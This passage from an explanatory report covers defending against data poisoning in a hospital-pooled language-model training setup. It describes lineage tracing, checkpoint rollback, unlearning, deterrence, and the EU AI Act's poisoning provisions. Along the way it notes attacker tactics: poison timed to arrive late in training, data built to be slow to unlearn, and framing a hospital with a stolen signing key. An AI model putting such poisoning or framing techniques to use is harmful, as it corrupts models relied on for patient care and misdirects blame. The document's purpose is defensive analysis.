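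The evidence for large language models is much weaker. Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro (2026), in *Sovereign Context Protocol*, list several newer methods, including one for models fine-tuned with LoRA and one for free text. They call these forensic tools for researchers, but the list gives no error rates for finding poison. Without those rates, an operator should treat a high influence score as a reason to read the document, not as grounds for accusing its supplier.

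### Follow the lineage in both directions

Suppose the search flags 246 reports. The lineage entries show that 242 came from Hospital 17 and four from other hospitals. The four are probably false alarms, though someone should still read them.

The operator should next compare each flagged report with the version Hospital 17 signed. If the signed version contains the strange phrase, the poison entered at the hospital, or someone else used the hospital's key to sign the report. If only the training copy contains it, somebody changed the report after it arrived, and the operator should investigate its own staff. Without the signed version, the operator could easily blame the wrong organisation.

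In federated learning, the operator has model updates to search instead of reports. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this.

The operator then follows the lineage forwards. Hospital 17's reports may have gone into several datasets, and each dataset into several models. Any other organisations that fine-tuned those models need a warning. Indirect uses are easy to overlook. If the operator used the backdoored model to label new reports, its mistakes may now be in a dataset that contains nothing from Hospital 17.

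### Retrain from the start or from a checkpoint

Retraining from scratch without the suspect data is the most thorough repair, but it also takes the most compute. Rollback takes less, because the operator loads a checkpoint from before the suspect data entered training and continues without that data.

Suppose the model trains once on the 1,000,000 reports, in the order they arrived, at 25,000 reports a day. The run takes 40 days, and the operator saves a checkpoint every two days. Hospital 17 joined the pool late, so all of its 25,000 reports came after the first 850,000 from other hospitals. The lineage record lists which batches the model trained on between checkpoints, so the operator knows that the day 34 checkpoint predates any training on Hospital 17's data.

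| Repair | Reports to train on | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining without Hospital 17 | 975,000 | 39 days |
| Rollback, leaving out Hospital 17 | 125,000 | 5 days |
| Rollback, leaving out only the 1,900 reports from the 19 nights of the intrusion | 148,100 | 6 days |

The batch-level record saves 34 days. If the operator knew only that the pool included Hospital 17, it couldn't tell which checkpoints were clean and would have to start again.

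These savings depend on the order of training. Developers often shuffle their data. The first of 250 poisoned reports would then appear, on average, after about 4,000 reports, on the first day, so every checkpoint would be suspect. An operator could keep rollback useful by training on new contributors' data last. However, training on clean data tends to weaken a backdoor, and poison that arrives last has the least clean training after it.

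Retraining can also fail. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that the new model will learn the same backdoor from any poison the investigators missed. With source labels, the operator can leave out everything from Hospital 17, including poison that nobody recognised, and lose only 2.5% of the pool.

### Does unlearning remove poison?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers first developed it for privacy, so that a company could honour a request to delete someone's data without retraining the model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the data.

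*MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on an image model whose training data had been poisoned with false labels or a backdoor, and found that their effectiveness varied a lot with the attack and its settings. One method, PGU, kept the model accurate when it unlearned 2,500 falsely labelled images, but not when it unlearned 5,000. The tests assumed that the owner had already identified the poison, which is often the hardest part.

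Schoepf and Foster studied the more realistic case in which the owner has found only some of the poisoned data. Their method uses this partial sample to try to remove the whole backdoor from the model. It removed poison more effectively than the method they built on and reduced the model's accuracy less, by 1.41% on average compared with 5.68%.

An attacker can use unlearning requests to waste an operator's computing power. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes a contributor who supplies data designed to be slow to unlearn, then asks the operator to unlearn it. The attack works against unlearning methods whose running time depends on the data, and it doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate.

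For the hospital model, unlearning makes sense as a temporary measure while the operator retrains. The operator can check that the known phrase no longer works, but that check wouldn't reveal a second trigger that nobody has found.

### Does the threat of tracing deter attackers?

Shan and colleagues argue that tracing can prevent attacks as well as explain them, because an attacker can keep trying to get past a defence but has to answer for the attack if tracing succeeds even once.

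The argument works only if a real person or organisation is behind the key, there is a fair chance of tracing the poison, and the attacker cares about the penalty. Suppose somebody offers an employee $50,000 to poison the pool, and getting caught would cost the employee $500,000 in future earnings. If the employee thinks only about money, a 10% chance of getting caught cancels out the bribe. With an anonymous key, or a backdoor that nobody notices, the chance of getting caught is close to zero, so the size of the penalty hardly matters.

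The argument fits a contracted hospital best. The operator knows who the hospital is, and the hospital could lose its contract, its reputation and its access to the shared model. Its data manager could lose their career. The weak point is the chance of tracing the poison, because somebody first has to notice that something is wrong with the model.

The threat of being exposed as an attacker doesn't deter a careless contractor, because it isn't planning an attack. But a labelling company may improve its security if its contract makes it pay for poisoned data that gets in through a shared password. This works less well if the company is so small that it could close instead of paying.

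An anonymous web author has little to fear, because they can abandon a blocked website and start another for a few dollars. Protesters who openly publish corrupted text may even welcome the attention.

A state that poisons training data can protect its own people from foreign courts, and may consider a diplomatic complaint a minor consequence. It also has the skill to work through someone else's account, such as a hospital's, so tracing would lead to the hospital rather than the state. Tracing still helps to close the route the state used, but probably won't deter it from trying another.

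Shan and colleagues assert that tracing deters attackers, and Panchigar and colleagues make a similar claim about logs and contractual penalties for companies that misuse licensed content, but neither group tested its claim. No study seems to have measured whether provenance reduces poisoning. Such a study would be difficult because researchers would have to compare attack rates in pools with and without provenance, and successful attackers would be missing from the figures.

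### Framing an innocent hospital

Reliable tracing can also give attackers a new motive, which is to frame a participant. Someone who wants Hospital 17 expelled could steal its key, sign 250 poisoned reports and wait for the operator to trace them to the hospital. This is more likely to work when the operator places more trust in its provenance record.

An attacker may not need the key. Shan and colleagues warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone designs an input that makes the tool blame an innocent supplier, though they think this would be difficult without access to the training data. Rose and colleagues also warn that people who report wrong answers could choose them to incriminate a contributor. Their system relies on these people being honest, but they suggest that cryptographic commitments could help.

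The operator should therefore treat the data and the accusation separately. It can quarantine Hospital 17's reports the same day, because they are easy to restore. Before accusing anyone, it should look for evidence that someone with a stolen key couldn't have changed, such as the scanner's own list of scans or login records from a separate system. Shan and colleagues also want a person to confirm the findings before anyone makes a lasting decision.

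The penalty should depend on what the hospital did. If the operator expels any hospital whose key is used to sign poisoned data, hospitals will have a reason to hide key thefts. It would be better to penalise poor key protection or late reporting, and let a hospital that reports promptly stay. Cinà and colleagues mention reducing a user's privileges as an alternative to exclusion. For Hospital 17, this could mean having a sample of each batch checked by hand for the next year.

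### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act mentions data poisoning by name, but its rules on it cover only "high-risk" systems and don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The change took effect three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

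If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Several articles bear on poisoning:

- **Article 10** requires providers, the organisations that develop a system and market it or put it into service under their own name, to manage their training data properly. Their practices must cover the origin of the data and steps such as labelling and cleaning.
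- **Article 15** requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning. It also covers tampering with pre-trained components, which the Act calls model poisoning.
- **Articles 17 and 18** require documented procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and filtering data. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.
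- **Article 20** requires a provider that finds its system doesn't comply to fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the system presents a serious enough risk, the provider must also investigate the causes immediately.

An operator could satisfy Article 10 with a good description of each hospital's dataset. None of these articles specifically requires hashes, digital signatures or a lineage entry for each report. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which providers must normally keep for at least six months, but these record how the system operates in use, not which reports trained it. An operator could therefore have all the required paperwork and still be unable to tell which checkpoint came before Hospital 17's data.

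The requirements may become even lighter for medical devices. The amended Act allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product's own safety rules give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a pool that trains only research models has no duties under these articles.

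The duties in these articles fall on the provider, which in the example is the operator. Hospital 17 doesn't become a provider just by supplying reports, and Article 20 doesn't require the operator to identify who poisoned them. If the operator wants hospitals to sign batches, report stolen keys promptly and help with an investigation, it therefore has to put these duties in its contract with each hospital.
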